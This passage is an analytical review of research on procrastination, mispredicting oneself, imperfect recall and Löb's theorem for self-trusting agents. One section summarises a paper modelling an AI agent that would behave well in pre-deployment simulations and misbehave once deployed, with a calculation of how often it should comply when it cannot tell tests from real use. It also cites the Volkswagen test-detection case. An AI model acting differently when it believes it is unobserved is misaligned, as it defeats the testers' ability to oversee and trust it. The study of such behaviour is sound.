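As with the grant applicants earlier, overconfidence corrects itself but underconfidence can last. A planner that leaves a weak-willed doer free keeps seeing how the doer behaves, so it can learn that it was overconfident. But suppose the planner is 70 per cent sure that the doer is strong-willed, remembers only whether the doer exercised, and thinks only about the day ahead. After one missed day, its confidence falls to 48 per cent, below the 56 per cent needed to make leaving the choice open worthwhile. It binds the doer from then on and sees no further evidence, although even a strong-willed doer skips one day in four. A patient planner would experiment for longer, but it could still end up permanently binding a strong-willed doer.

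Partial commitments can prevent this. Suppose the agent pays a deposit of 28 and gets 37.5 back if it exercises. A weak-willed doer then exercises whenever the effort is below 75, exactly when it should, and on average the agent recovers its deposit. Because the doer still has a choice, the planner keeps learning. Ali proves that learning succeeds in the long run if, for any doer that is best fully bound and any other doer that is not, some commitment would fully bind the first but leave the second some freedom. Saving meets this condition, since people can lock some of their money away and remain free to save more.

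Ali's planner has no present bias, so it never procrastinates on learning, whereas Christensen and Murooka's agent is present-biased when it decides whether to learn. Ali's model also implies, awkwardly, that in the long run people err only by being too disciplined. He answers that overoptimism can last a long time, especially when someone is learning about an activity and their own temptation at the same time.

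### Drawing the wrong conclusion

An agent can also learn to predict its behavior without learning the reason for it. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) models someone who remembers what he did but not why, and never doubts his good motives. When he does something he didn't expect, he revises some other belief instead. For example, a smoker who smokes more than he meant to may decide that cigarettes help him concentrate.

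Suppose that the hours of television a man watches each evening equal its appeal minus the weight he gives to being tired the next day. The appeal is really 5 and the harm is 4, but he counts only half of the harm. If he knew this, he would watch for 5 − 2 = 3 hours. He is convinced that he counts all of it, so at first he expects to watch for 5 − 4 = 1 hour but watches for 3. He concludes that television must be more appealing than he had thought. This belief makes him watch more, which seems to confirm the belief.

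If an evening's appeal to him depends half on his general opinion of television and half on what is on that night, his opinion settles at 9. He then predicts that he will watch for 9 − 4 = 5 hours. The appeal he feels is the average of his opinion, 9, and the appeal of what is on, 5. That average is 7, so he watches for 7 − 2 = 5 hours. His forecast is now correct, but he watches two hours more than he would if he understood himself. The mistake shows only when something changes. If the harm doubles because he has to get up early, he predicts 1 hour and watches for 3.

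This is a problem for researchers who test self-knowledge by comparing predictions with conduct, because the man would pass their test. Heidhues and colleagues argue that something similar happens with experienced payday-loan borrowers. A study by Allcott and colleagues found that these borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives. Heidhues and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fedyk in which the average participant understood other people's present bias almost perfectly but was completely naive about their own. The model shows how people could keep a flattering view of their motives through years of accurate records, though it doesn't explain why they cling to that view.

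### Forgetting

An agent with no present bias can still fail by overestimating its memory. Suppose a report worth 10 would take 4 units of effort today, or 3 next week, when the agent has more free time. Writing it today is worth 6. Waiting is worth 7 if the agent remembers the report and nothing if it forgets, so it should wait only if its chance of remembering is above 6/7. An agent that puts this chance at 95 per cent waits. If the true figure is 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 3.5 on average, and the agent would have done better to write the report today, as it would have if it had known the true figure.

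Forgetting and present bias call for different remedies. A reminder next week to write the report solves the problem for an agent that is only forgetful. If the agent is also present-biased, the reminder could backfire, because it removes the risk of forgetting, which was a reason to write the report today. The agent may then wait for the reminder and put the report off again when it comes.

Forgetting can also block learning. Someone who forgets a form and never thinks of it again won't notice the failure. Others may lose track of their past behavior. Heidhues and colleagues cite a study by Carrera and colleagues in which people changed their expectations about future gym visits after being told how often they had gone. They would have had no reason to do so if they had already taken their attendance into account.

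### Predictions and conduct in experiments

Some of the best-known evidence that people mispredict themselves comes from gyms. According to *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020), studies by DellaVigna and Malmendier and by Acland and Levy show that gym members systematically overestimate how often they will go, even when the mistake costs them money. The overestimates matter because choosing a flat monthly fee over paying by the visit would prove little by itself, since someone who knew about her present bias might choose the flat fee to make each visit free. But the overestimates don't show what members are wrong about. A member may underestimate her present bias or how busy she will be.

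Augenblick and Rabin's experiment on unpleasant work leaves a similar question open. Breig and colleagues report that participants' predictions of how much work they would choose suggest that they didn't understand their own present bias. Participants also volunteered for less future work when asked just after finishing a batch of tasks than just before. Augenblick and Rabin attribute this to people assuming that they will feel in future as they feel now. Breig and colleagues point out that people might instead have been too optimistic about the work and corrected themselves after doing some. Measuring predictions is also difficult because people may try to live up to them. In Augenblick and Rabin's data, participants almost always chose an amount of work within a range they had predicted.

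Breig and colleagues designed an experiment to separate present bias from optimism about free time. Over two weeks, 209 students divided ten short, dull computer tasks between Monday and Wednesday evening. They chose the split on Monday morning and could revise it that evening, just before starting work. The evening choice normally had an 80% chance of counting, but students could give the morning choice that chance instead by agreeing to do extra tasks. At the start of the second week, 109 of the students received a neutral report on whether they had moved any work the week before and how far they had missed their predicted bedtimes.

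The report should affect the two kinds of procrastinator differently. A student who had underestimated her present bias might now pay more to bind herself, but she would still divide the work the same way, because that depends on her actual bias, not her estimate of it. A student who had underestimated how busy she would be should plan less work for Monday and put off less of it.

Among students who received no report, each task put off in the first week was associated with another 0.33 put off in the second. The report reduced this figure by 0.41, to roughly zero. It also raised the number of tasks students would take on in exchange for commitment by 0.44 for each task they had put off. Of the students who had received the report and had moved work in the first week, Breig and colleagues judged that 25 per cent acted as if they had learned about their present bias, 39 per cent about the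 demands on their time, and 21 per cent about both. The other 15 per cent fitted neither pattern.

I wouldn't put much weight on those percentages. Only 15 per cent of the students put work off in the first week, and another 15 per cent brought it forward, so the average delay was close to zero. The classification therefore covers only about 30 people, each compared with a single similar student who had received no report. The report might also have made students feel mildly reproached, although Breig and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none.

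I find the bedtime evidence more persuasive. On average, students went to bed 38 minutes later than they had predicted that morning, despite years of experience with their own bedtimes. The report made them 13 percentage points less likely to be late. Some of the predictions may have been hopes, since nobody was paid for accuracy, and the lateness could come from present bias, unexpected work or both. But the report only described what had happened to the students a few days earlier, so it should have made no difference if they had learned from those events automatically. This gives some support to Christensen and Murooka's assumption that people have to stop and think before they learn from their own past.

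Some people know that they need help. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found a robust demand for self-imposed deadlines among students who already had a fixed deadline. In Breig and colleagues' experiment, 28 per cent of students were willing to do at least one extra task to commit themselves, though 22 per cent were willing to do one to stay flexible.

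### Delay without misprediction

Some delay may be a sensible response to hard choices. Jagga, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *Modeling procrastination as rational metareasoning about task effort*, start from the fact that extra thought helps little when the evidence is weak. In their simulations, doubling the time spent on a task with very weak evidence reduced the error rate only from 40 to 35 per cent. With strong evidence, 25 per cent more time cut the error rate by more than half. It therefore makes sense to decide quickly when a task involves many decisions with weak evidence. In the model, people become willing to act on less evidence as a deadline approaches, so they start such tasks late.

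To test this, Jagga and colleagues had 36 students search a grid for a hidden prize. In some grids the smaller rewards pointed clearly towards the prize, and in others they gave little guidance. Students said they would be more likely to put off the games with poor guidance, while the size of the grid had only a weak effect. But the experiment measured how likely students thought they were to procrastinate and didn't observe any actual delay, so it relies on the kind of self-prediction that the other studies call into question. The theory also doesn't explain why a student who knows she will settle for quick decisions in the end doesn't make them today. Jagga and colleagues assume that only the approaching deadline lowers her standards.

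*Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* (Chebolu and Dayan, 2024) uses records of actual delay from 173 psychology students, who had to spend at least seven hours taking part in research studies during a 16-week semester. The students' patterns of work fell into eight groups, from those who finished early to those who did nearly everything just before the deadline. Chebolu and Dayan then simulated several kinds of agent to see which could reproduce these patterns.

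Three different kinds of agent could leave most of the work until late in the semester. The first discounts the future consistently and gets its credit only at the end, so it plans to work late and does. The second waits for a study that interests it. Its patience causes the delay, because an impatient agent would take whatever is available now. Only the third breaks its own plans. It discounts future effort more steeply than future rewards, so it plans to begin in two weeks, and two weeks later it plans to begin in another two. In one case, a mistaken self-assessment reduced delay, because simulated students who underestimated how efficiently they worked started sooner.

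Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulations with the students' records by eye and did not fit them statistically, so they can't say how many students resembled each agent. Their consistent discounter also has to be very impatient. It values each week at 0.9 times the week before, which would make $1,000 a year from now worth about $4 today. Fischer, in *Read This Paper Even Later*, likewise objects that fully rational accounts need extreme impatience to produce serious procrastination, and adds that they can't explain procrastination that people don't want. Modeling a student as waiting for an interesting study doesn't require extreme impatience, but it still doesn't explain why some people wish they had started sooner.

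No study here measures how much procrastination comes from misprediction. A rush before a deadline is weak evidence of it, since agents that predict their own behavior perfectly can rush too. Broken forecasts are better evidence, but some come from optimism about free time, and a person can misjudge that because of outside events, such as a surprise assignment. In Breig and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of the classified students, perhaps 15 people, acted as if they had learned about their own bias. I suspect misprediction matters most for things people do repeatedly without keeping count, such as going to bed or to the gym, and explains less of the work students leave until the end of a semester.

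## Failed coordination between selves that share a goal

An agent's selves can fail to coordinate even when they want exactly the same thing. A present-biased agent's selves want different things, since each would rather leave the work to a later one. In the example of the unwritten report, both selves cared about the same total, yet doing neither step was still an equilibrium, though a fragile one. A bad outcome lasts longer if later selves would react badly to any change or would not notice it.

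### A routine that no self will break

The post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, which described Dean and his late nights, also contains a formal model in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same short list of options. Each temporal self is a function that takes the history of earlier choices and returns an option. Every option has a fixed value, and all the selves want to maximize the sum of these values, with later values discounted at a constant rate. There is no present bias, so no self disagrees with an earlier one about which future is best.

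Each self also has beliefs about which functions its successors are. A function returns an option for every possible history, so these beliefs cover what later selves would do even after choices that no self actually makes. The post calls an agent locally rational if each self, given its actual history, chooses the option it believes is best when the other selves stay as they are.

Suppose a woman can exercise once a day. Swimming is worth 2 to her, running 1 and staying at home 0. Her discount factor is 0.9. Each day's self runs if every earlier self has run, and otherwise stays at home.

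If today's self runs, all the later ones will run too, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If she swims, she gets 2 today and nothing afterwards, so she runs. Swimming every day would be worth 20, but no single self can bring that about.

She correctly expects her later selves to run, and she is also right that, under the rule, they would give up if she swam. Because of how they would respond, she never swims, and she loses half of what she could have had. Patience makes this worse, since if her discount factor were below 0.5, running for ever would be worth less than 2 and she would at least swim once.

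Self-ignorance therefore isn't the cause here, because she would have failed even if she had known the truth about herself. The full truth about her later selves would only confirm today's choice. But a second woman might believe the same things about herself and be wrong, because after one swim she would in fact keep swimming. She also runs every day, and each day she correctly predicts that she will run tomorrow. Her only mistake is about what would happen if she swam, and she never discovers it because she never swims. She would do better if she knew the truth. Both women's forecasts match their conduct perfectly, so this is another case in which accurate predictions don't show that an agent understands itself.

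The post contrasts Dean with Charlie, who also stays up late, but does so because she would feel guilty about going to bed after an unproductive day. She may be quite sure that tomorrow's self would work hard after a good night's sleep, but none of her selves is willing to be the one that rests. Trusting her later selves more, which might be all that Dean needs to do with his, would therefore not help her.

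### Whether the later selves would carry out the threat

The first woman's rule relies on what game theorists would call a non-credible threat. If she swims on Monday, the rule tells every later self to stay at home. But Tuesday's self could gain 2 by swimming and would lose nothing, because the selves after her were going to stay at home anyway. She has no reason to follow the rule, so Monday's self has no reason to fear it. Local rationality misses this because it checks each self only against the history that actually occurs, in which no self has swum.

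Subgame perfection is a stricter standard, requiring each player's choice to be the best one after every possible history, including those that never arise. Threats between different people can meet this standard because the punisher may gain from punishing or expect to suffer for being lenient. Selves that share a goal have no such motive, since a self that reduces the total also hurts itself.

In the exercise example, the threat is not credible. After any history, a self can get 2 by swimming, whatever the later selves do, so no threat of a total below 2 is credible. A self that swims therefore gets 2 today and at least 0.9 × 2 from the selves that follow, for a total of at least 3.8, so no threat of less than 3.8 is credible either. Repeating this step raises the minimum to 5.42, then to about 6.9, and after seven steps to about 10.4, which is more than she gets from running. The minimum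 keeps rising towards 20, and the only way to get 20 is to swim every day.

The same reasoning applies to any selves that share a discounted goal and remember everything. It rests on game theory's one-shot-deviation principle. If no self could do better by changing its own choice, after any history, then no larger change of plan would do better either. The bad equilibrium in the report example fails this test because leaving a finished outline unused would not be the morning self's best choice.

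The post raises the objection itself but does not accept subgame perfection as the right standard. It argues that the standard assumes either that agents fix their whole plan at the start and carry it out whatever happens, or that they reconsider at every step. In the first case, agents can make any threat they like. As for the second, real people don't always reconsider; they sometimes take revenge when it no longer benefits them, and some institutions, such as prisons, have the same tendency built in. The post concludes that the threat could be credible for an agent that saw itself as wholly untrustworthy and was willing to punish itself for ever to stay in line.

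This reply shows that an agent could carry out such a threat, but it doesn't explain why an agent would make it. A vengeful person may benefit from a reputation that stops others from harming her. The runner's threat, however, stops her from swimming, even though all her selves would welcome her doing so. If she could fix a plan in advance, she would plan to swim.

The rule therefore needs some other origin. It might have made sense when the only alternative to a run was a day on the sofa, and a bounded agent might keep applying it after a pool opened nearby. The post's model cannot represent this kind of history, because its selves have beliefs about what their successors will do, but not about what those successors believe or how well they reason. The post lists this as something to add, and also proposes a remedy based on identity, which a later section discusses.

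### Forgetting where the keys are

The unravelling argument works only if every self knows what the earlier ones did. Without memory, the runner's selves couldn't punish a swim because they wouldn't know it had happened, so she would be free to swim. In other cases, forgetting creates a bad equilibrium that memory would remove.

Game theorists model forgetting with information sets, groups of situations the agent cannot tell apart. The agent has to follow the same rule throughout an information set, just as the robber had to type the same code whatever the banker had chosen. An agent has perfect recall if it can always work out which information sets it has passed through and what it did at each. Otherwise it has imperfect recall.

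*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an agent has to make the same choice twice and can't remember the first choice when it makes the second. Suppose an agent puts its keys away every evening, either on a hook by the door or in a coat pocket. In the morning it can't remember where they are, and it has time to look in only one place before its bus leaves. Finding the keys on the hook is worth 2, and finding them in the pocket is worth only 1 because keys kept there are slowly tearing the lining.

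| | Morning self tries the hook | Morning self tries the pocket |
|---|---|---|
| **Evening self uses the hook** | 2 | 0 |
| **Evening self uses the pocket** | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose the agent has always used the pocket. If only the evening self switches to the hook, the morning self will look in the pocket and miss the bus. If only the morning self switches, it will find nothing on the hook. Neither self can gain by changing alone, so the agent keeps using the pocket, although both selves would prefer the hook. In the electronic mail game a message gets lost, whereas here the evening self has no way to send one.

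A self should switch to the hook if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other self will use it, since 2 × 1/3 equals 1 × 2/3. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an equilibrium like keeping to the pocket can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best plan. If the hook were worth 100 instead of 2, keeping to the pocket would still be an equilibrium, but a self would switch if it saw even a 1 per cent chance that the other would do the same. Losses this large therefore last only if each self is almost certain that the other won't change.

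An agent that remembered where it had put its keys would not have this coordination problem. Its evening self would hang them on the hook, knowing that its morning self would go there to get them. A note on the door recording where the keys are would also solve the problem.

Each self in this example predicts the other correctly. The morning self doesn't remember what it did the night before, and if it did, one self could improve matters alone. Forgetting makes the failure possible but isn't enough to cause it, since an equally forgetful agent that had used the hook from the start would keep using it and never miss a bus.

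The model leaves out the possibility that the agent reasons its way to the hook, which both selves can see is better for both of them. It does so because it follows what game theorists call the multiselves approach. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes this as treating a forgetful player as a team whose members act independently on the player's behalf. Each member takes the others' behaviour as given.

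This seems too pessimistic for an alert person, who could decide at lunchtime to use the hook from now on. The decision works if both selves remember it, so the person has to remember one plan instead of each evening's choice. It is less likely to work for someone who puts the keys away while thinking about something else.

### The absent-minded driver

Some forgetful agents can't tell whether they have been in the same situation before, which is called absentmindedness. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A man is driving home at night on a motorway with two identical-looking exits. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. Taking the first is worth 0, and passing both is worth 1. When he comes to an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

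If the absent-minded driver remembered only how many exits he had passed, he would pass the first, take the second and get a payoff of 4. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) makes the general point that players who know how many actions they have taken can't be absent-minded, even if they forget what the actions were.

Without any count, a plan such as "always exit" takes him off at the first exit for 0, and "always continue" takes him past both for 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability *c* at each exit, he takes the second one with probability *c*(1 − *c*) and passes both with probability *c*². The plan is therefore worth

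4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*².

The expected payoff is largest, at 4/3, when *c* is 2/3. He could achieve this by rolling a die at each exit and continuing on a roll of 1 to 4. He would get home only two times in nine, but no other plan available to him has a higher expected payoff. His poor memory therefore lowers his expected payoff by 4 − 4/3, or about 2.7.

He has to roll at each exit, not once before setting off. If he used a single roll to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", he could never average more than 1. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that for players with perfect recall, it makes no difference whether they randomise once over whole plans or separately at each step. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) explains that the theorem fails for forgetful players, who would need memory to stick to the result of a single roll.

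### What the driver should believe at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to change his mind for no reason. Suppose he sets out planning always to continue, which is the better of the two plans that don't involve chance. When he arrives at an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting is then worth 2 on average (0 at the first exit, 4 at the second), which is more than the 1 he will get by continuing. He now wants to exit, though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. But if he is a driver who exits, he would already have left at the first exit, so this must be the first and he should continue, which brings him back to his original plan.

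Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. His best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. In every three trips, he reaches the first exit three times and the second twice on average, so when he is at an exit, the chance that it is the first is 3/5. Suppose he can decide only what to do at this exit and will follow his plan at any other. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second. Overall, continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

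This calculation rests on two assumptions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) set out the alternatives to both in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. One assumption is about belief. The driver counted every arrival at an exit, a method called generalised thirding. He could instead count each trip once, however many exits it passes, which is called generalised double halving. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and remembers no earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should put the chance of heads at 1/3 or 1/2 when she wakes.

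The other assumption is about what the driver's choice affects. According to causal decision theory, choosing to exit here does nothing to change what he does at the other exit. According to evidential decision theory, his choice here is evidence that he chooses in the same way at every exit that looks like this one, so he should evaluate it as a choice for both. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the two choices are linked only because his memory is imperfect. This table shows what three combinations imply for a driver who has been following the best plan:

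| How he forms beliefs | What he takes his choice to affect | What he wants to do |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every arrival | This exit only | Keep to the plan |
| Counts each trip once | Both exits | Keep to the plan |
| Counts every arrival | Both exits | Continue with probability 1/3 |

A driver who followed the last combination at every exit would average 1 instead of 4/3, because it gives extra weight to trips that reach the second exit. These trips contain two arrivals, so they count double in his beliefs, and at each arrival he credits his choice with the result of the whole trip.

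Much of the dispute goes away once the driver pairs each kind of belief with the right decision theory. Tewolde and colleagues report that the best plan is always stable under both of the matching combinations, so an agent following it never sees a reason to change. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to their critics that they had set out to expose weaknesses in the usual model of forgetful decisions. They seem to have had a point, since the model needs two further assumptions before it can be used to choose an action at an exit.

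### Stable plans that are not the best

The best plan is always stable, but worse plans can be stable too. In the two-exit problem, the best plan is the only one that is stable on the causal view. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues has a version with three exits, in which the driver gets 6 if he takes the third and 0 otherwise. If he continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, he averages 8/9.

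Suppose the driver sets out intending to leave at every exit. When he reaches an exit, he knows that it is the first. On the causal view, continuing once would only take him to the second exit, where he would follow his plan and leave, for a payoff of 0, the same as leaving now. No single change helps, so the plan is stable even though it never gets him home. On the evidential view, he would be changing his behaviour at all the exits at once. Tossing a coin at each would be worth 6 × 1/8 = 0.75, so he abandons the plan.

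But evidential reasoning doesn't help the agent with the keys. The agent can tell the evening from the morning, so on this model its decision to use the hook in the evening is no evidence that it will try the hook in the morning. Tewolde and colleagues show that the causal and evidential approaches always agree when there is no absentmindedness. Under either theory, an agent can therefore settle into an inferior routine if leaving it would require changing what the agent does in two situations it can tell apart.

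The two places may not be so different, since the same agent is reasoning about the same problem at both. If it decides in the evening that the hook is better, perhaps that is good evidence that it will decide the same in the morning. The formal theory rules out this inference by treating every information set as separate. Whether that is right probably depends on the agent. An agent that thinks carefully every time has better evidence about its other self than one whose evening choice came from an unusual moment of attention.

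### Forgetting by design

These models are an awkward fit for people, who forget irregularly. Software forgets more predictably. For example, copies of one program may run on many devices without sharing what they learn, so each acts without information that another had. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) treat this as a form of imperfect recall.

A developer may also want a system to forget. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an AI agent that a tester runs in simulations before deciding whether to deploy it. The agent can't distinguish a simulation from real use, and it doesn't remember whether the tester has already simulated it, so its position is like the driver's. In one example, the agent gets 10 for doing what it prefers after deployment and 1 for doing what the tester wants. If it misbehaves in a simulation, it gets nothing.

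In a simplified version, the tester always runs exactly one simulation. An agent with a memory would behave well in the simulation, misbehave afterwards and get 10. A forgetful agent has to behave well with the same probability *g* in the simulation and after deployment, so its plan has an expected value of *g*(10 − 9*g*). This is highest, at about 2.8, when *g* is 5/9. With two simulations the best value of *g* rises to about 0.74, and with nine the agent does best by always behaving well, even after deployment. The agent's ignorance of its own past lowers the value it can expect, but helps the tester as long as nothing in the simulation reveals that it is a test. Tewolde and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected that an emissions test was under way.

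### How hard it is to find the best plan

The driver could find his best plan with a line of algebra. In more complicated problems, a forgetful agent may not be able to work out what its selves ought to do, even if it knows everything about how they behave.

An agent with perfect recall and no opponents can find its best plan in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably as the problem gets larger. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the task is NP-hard with imperfect recall, so no known method solves every case quickly. It remains NP-hard even when the agent is not absentminded, has only two options at each decision, and makes at most three decisions.

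Their proof of this uses a kind of quiz. An examiner has a long list of conditions, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", picks one at random, and asks the agent whether each of its three variables is true, one at a time. The agent sees only the current variable and remembers neither its earlier answers nor which variables they were about. It wins if its answers satisfy the condition. To be certain of winning, its selves need a set of answers that satisfies every condition on the list, and finding such a set is one of the best-known hard problems in computer science. An approximate answer is also hard to find. The 2026 paper notes that it is still NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a given value or every plan falls short of it by a fixed margin, as long as that margin is under an eighth of the range of payoffs.

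A plan that is merely stable is easier to find. The value of a forgetful agent's plan is always a polynomial in the plan's probabilities, as 4*c* − 3*c*² was for the driver. Gradient methods start from some plan and repeatedly adjust its probabilities in the direction that raises its value fastest. The 2023 paper shows that the plans where these methods stop are the ones that are stable on the causal view, with beliefs that count every arrival. The 2024 paper adds that the methods find such a plan in polynomial time if moderate precision is enough. Plans that are stable on the evidential view are harder to find when there is absentmindedness, and there is probably no efficient general method for agents with many options at each decision.

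Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The three-exit problem suggests caution, because causal reasoning can leave the driver with a plan worth nothing when tossing a coin would have been better.

The 2026 paper tested such methods on 61 problems, some with millions of possible situations. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished on only 28 per cent of them. Ordinary gradient descent reached a stable plan on 72 per cent. One version of regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better so far, did so on 90 per cent, usually faster and with plans at least as good.

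The faster methods all reached the best value on the problems where the paper reports one, so stable plans aren't necessarily bad. But these were the smaller problems, because the best value is known only where Gurobi finished. On one randomly generated problem with about 35,000 situations and payoffs between 0 and 1, the faster methods found stable plans worth between 0.92 and 0.95, while Gurobi had found one worth 1.00 when it ran out of time. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem on which all the faster methods end up with a plan arbitrarily worse than the best.

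An agent that stops at such a plan may know exactly what each of its selves will do and still not know that a different combination would be better. In that case, more computing time might help it, but more self-knowledge would not.

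## Trusting the reasoning of one's later selves

An agent can know exactly how its later self will reason and still be unable to rely on that self's conclusions. Suppose an agent is preparing a table of figures for a client. A single wrong figure would lose the contract, so the agent's rule is to send a figure only after proving it right. By evening it has proved half the figures, and it would like to leave the rest to its morning self, which will follow the same rule and use the same methods of proof. But leaving the work is also an action, so the agent first has to prove that whatever its morning self sends will be right. It can't do this without proving the remaining figures itself.

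The agent fails because of a limit on what any proof system can prove about itself. It has no present bias, forgets nothing, and has the same goal as its morning self.

### Provability and soundness

The agent's methods of proof make up a formal theory, which has fixed axioms and fixed rules for drawing conclusions from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, since a consistent theory can still prove a false statement.

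PA can also express claims about proofs. Logicians give every statement and every proof a code number, so checking a proof becomes a mechanical calculation. "There is a proof of A in PA" is then a statement about numbers, written □A. An evening self that uses PA can therefore reason about what a morning self using PA would prove.

Suppose the evening self learns that its morning self will prove A. It then knows □A. To get from there to A, it needs to prove

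□A → A,

or "if A is provable, then A is true". PA is sound if this holds for every A.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove □A → A, the statement that A is true if PA proves it, only if PA can already prove A. The same holds for any consistent theory that has mechanically checkable axioms and is at least as strong as PA. So unless the agent can already prove A, it cannot prove in advance that a later proof of A would be correct.

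Kurt Gödel had found a special case, his second incompleteness theorem, in 1931. If A is 0 = 1, then □A → A means that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency either. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA would therefore give a theory that is unsound but still consistent.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares Löb's proof to a bogus argument for believing in Santa Claus. Take a sentence S that means "Santa is real if S is true". Suppose S is true. Then Santa is real if S is true, because that is what S means. Since we are supposing that S is true, Santa is real. We have shown that Santa is real if S is true. But that is S itself, so S is true, and Santa is real.

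PA can't express "is true" for its own statements, so the bogus proof doesn't work there. But it can express "is provable", and Löb's proof uses that instead. It needs three facts about a theory T:

- **Proofs are checkable.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **Proofs combine.** T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B.
- **Provability is provable.** T proves □A → □□A.

Now assume that T proves □A → A. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence S that T proves to be equivalent to "if S is provable, then A", or □S → A. The rest of the argument takes place inside T until step 5:

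1. Suppose S is provable. Then so is □S → A, since the two are equivalent.
2. □S is provable too, because provability is provable.
3. Combining these proofs gives a proof of A. So □S → □A.
4. By assumption, □A → A. So □S → A.
5. T has now proved □S → A, which is equivalent to S. So T proves S.
6. Because proofs are checkable, T also proves □S.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give a proof of A.

The third fact resembles the KK principle, with "provable" in place of "known". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem also causes trouble for the standard logics of knowledge. They include counterparts of all three facts, along with KA → A, because only truths can be known. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences like S, Löb's argument derives A from KA → A, whatever A is. Logics of belief don't assume that beliefs are true, but they usually assume that the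 agent doesn't believe a contradiction, and the same argument derives a contradiction from that assumption. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. A reflective agent therefore has to give up at least one of these idealisations. KK is a candidate, for reasons separate from the argument about Mr Magoo's eyesight.

### Why the agent cannot approve its successor

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for an agent that acts only on proof. They were thinking of an AI system that builds its own successor, but a morning self is also a successor. The agent has a goal G and takes an action *b* only if it can prove *b* → G, meaning that if it takes *b*, it will achieve G. Suppose the agent and its successor both use the theory T:

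1. The successor will take *b* only if it has proved *b* → G in T.
2. The agent knows this, because it knows how the successor works.
3. So the agent can conclude that if the successor takes *b*, then *b* → G is provable in T.
4. To approve the successor, it has to conclude that *b* → G is true.
5. For that it needs □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G), for every *b* that the successor might take.
6. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions where it can already prove *b* → G.

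Researchers call an agent's difficulty in trusting its successor's reasoning the Löbian obstacle. The agent could avoid the obstacle by working out in advance everything its successor might do, but it would then have little need for a successor.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs. The assistant uses the same theory as the machine and reports that it has proved A. The machine can't act on this report, because it learns only that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass. The machine can't rely on its own future work either. Even if it has a short argument that it could prove A, it can't accept A until it writes out the proof, which may be astronomically long.

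Letting the machine act on □A (the statement that A is provable) whenever it may act on A fixes both of these cases, but not two others that Weaver gives. In one, the machine may act only if a condition holds for every number. It can prove that the condition is provable for each number, but it can't prove the general statement. In the other, the machine proves that either A is true or A is provable. Either would be a reason to act, but the machine has proved neither individually.

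Telling the agent the truth about itself helps only once. Suppose someone tells it that PA is sound, and it adds this to its axioms to form a new theory, PA+1. The agent can now approve a morning self that uses PA, so it can go to bed. But the agent itself now reasons in PA+1, which it can't prove is sound, so it again knows too little about its own reasoning.

According to *Self-referential theories* (2020), a truthful machine capable of arithmetic and self-reflection can't know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. But Timothy Carlson proved that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. The agent with the table of figures has a problem partly because it knows its own methods in full.

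An agent can still hand over its work if each self is willing to use a weaker theory than the one before. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is sound, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is sound, and so on. An agent that starts with PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA, where the chain ends. A job that takes ten handovers requires an agent that starts with at least PA+10, so the agent needs to know at the outset how many handovers the job might take.

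### Too much trust: the procrastination paradox

An endless job would need an endless chain of theories, each able to prove that the next is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a chain. Its theories are consistent but unsound, and a story about a button shows why.

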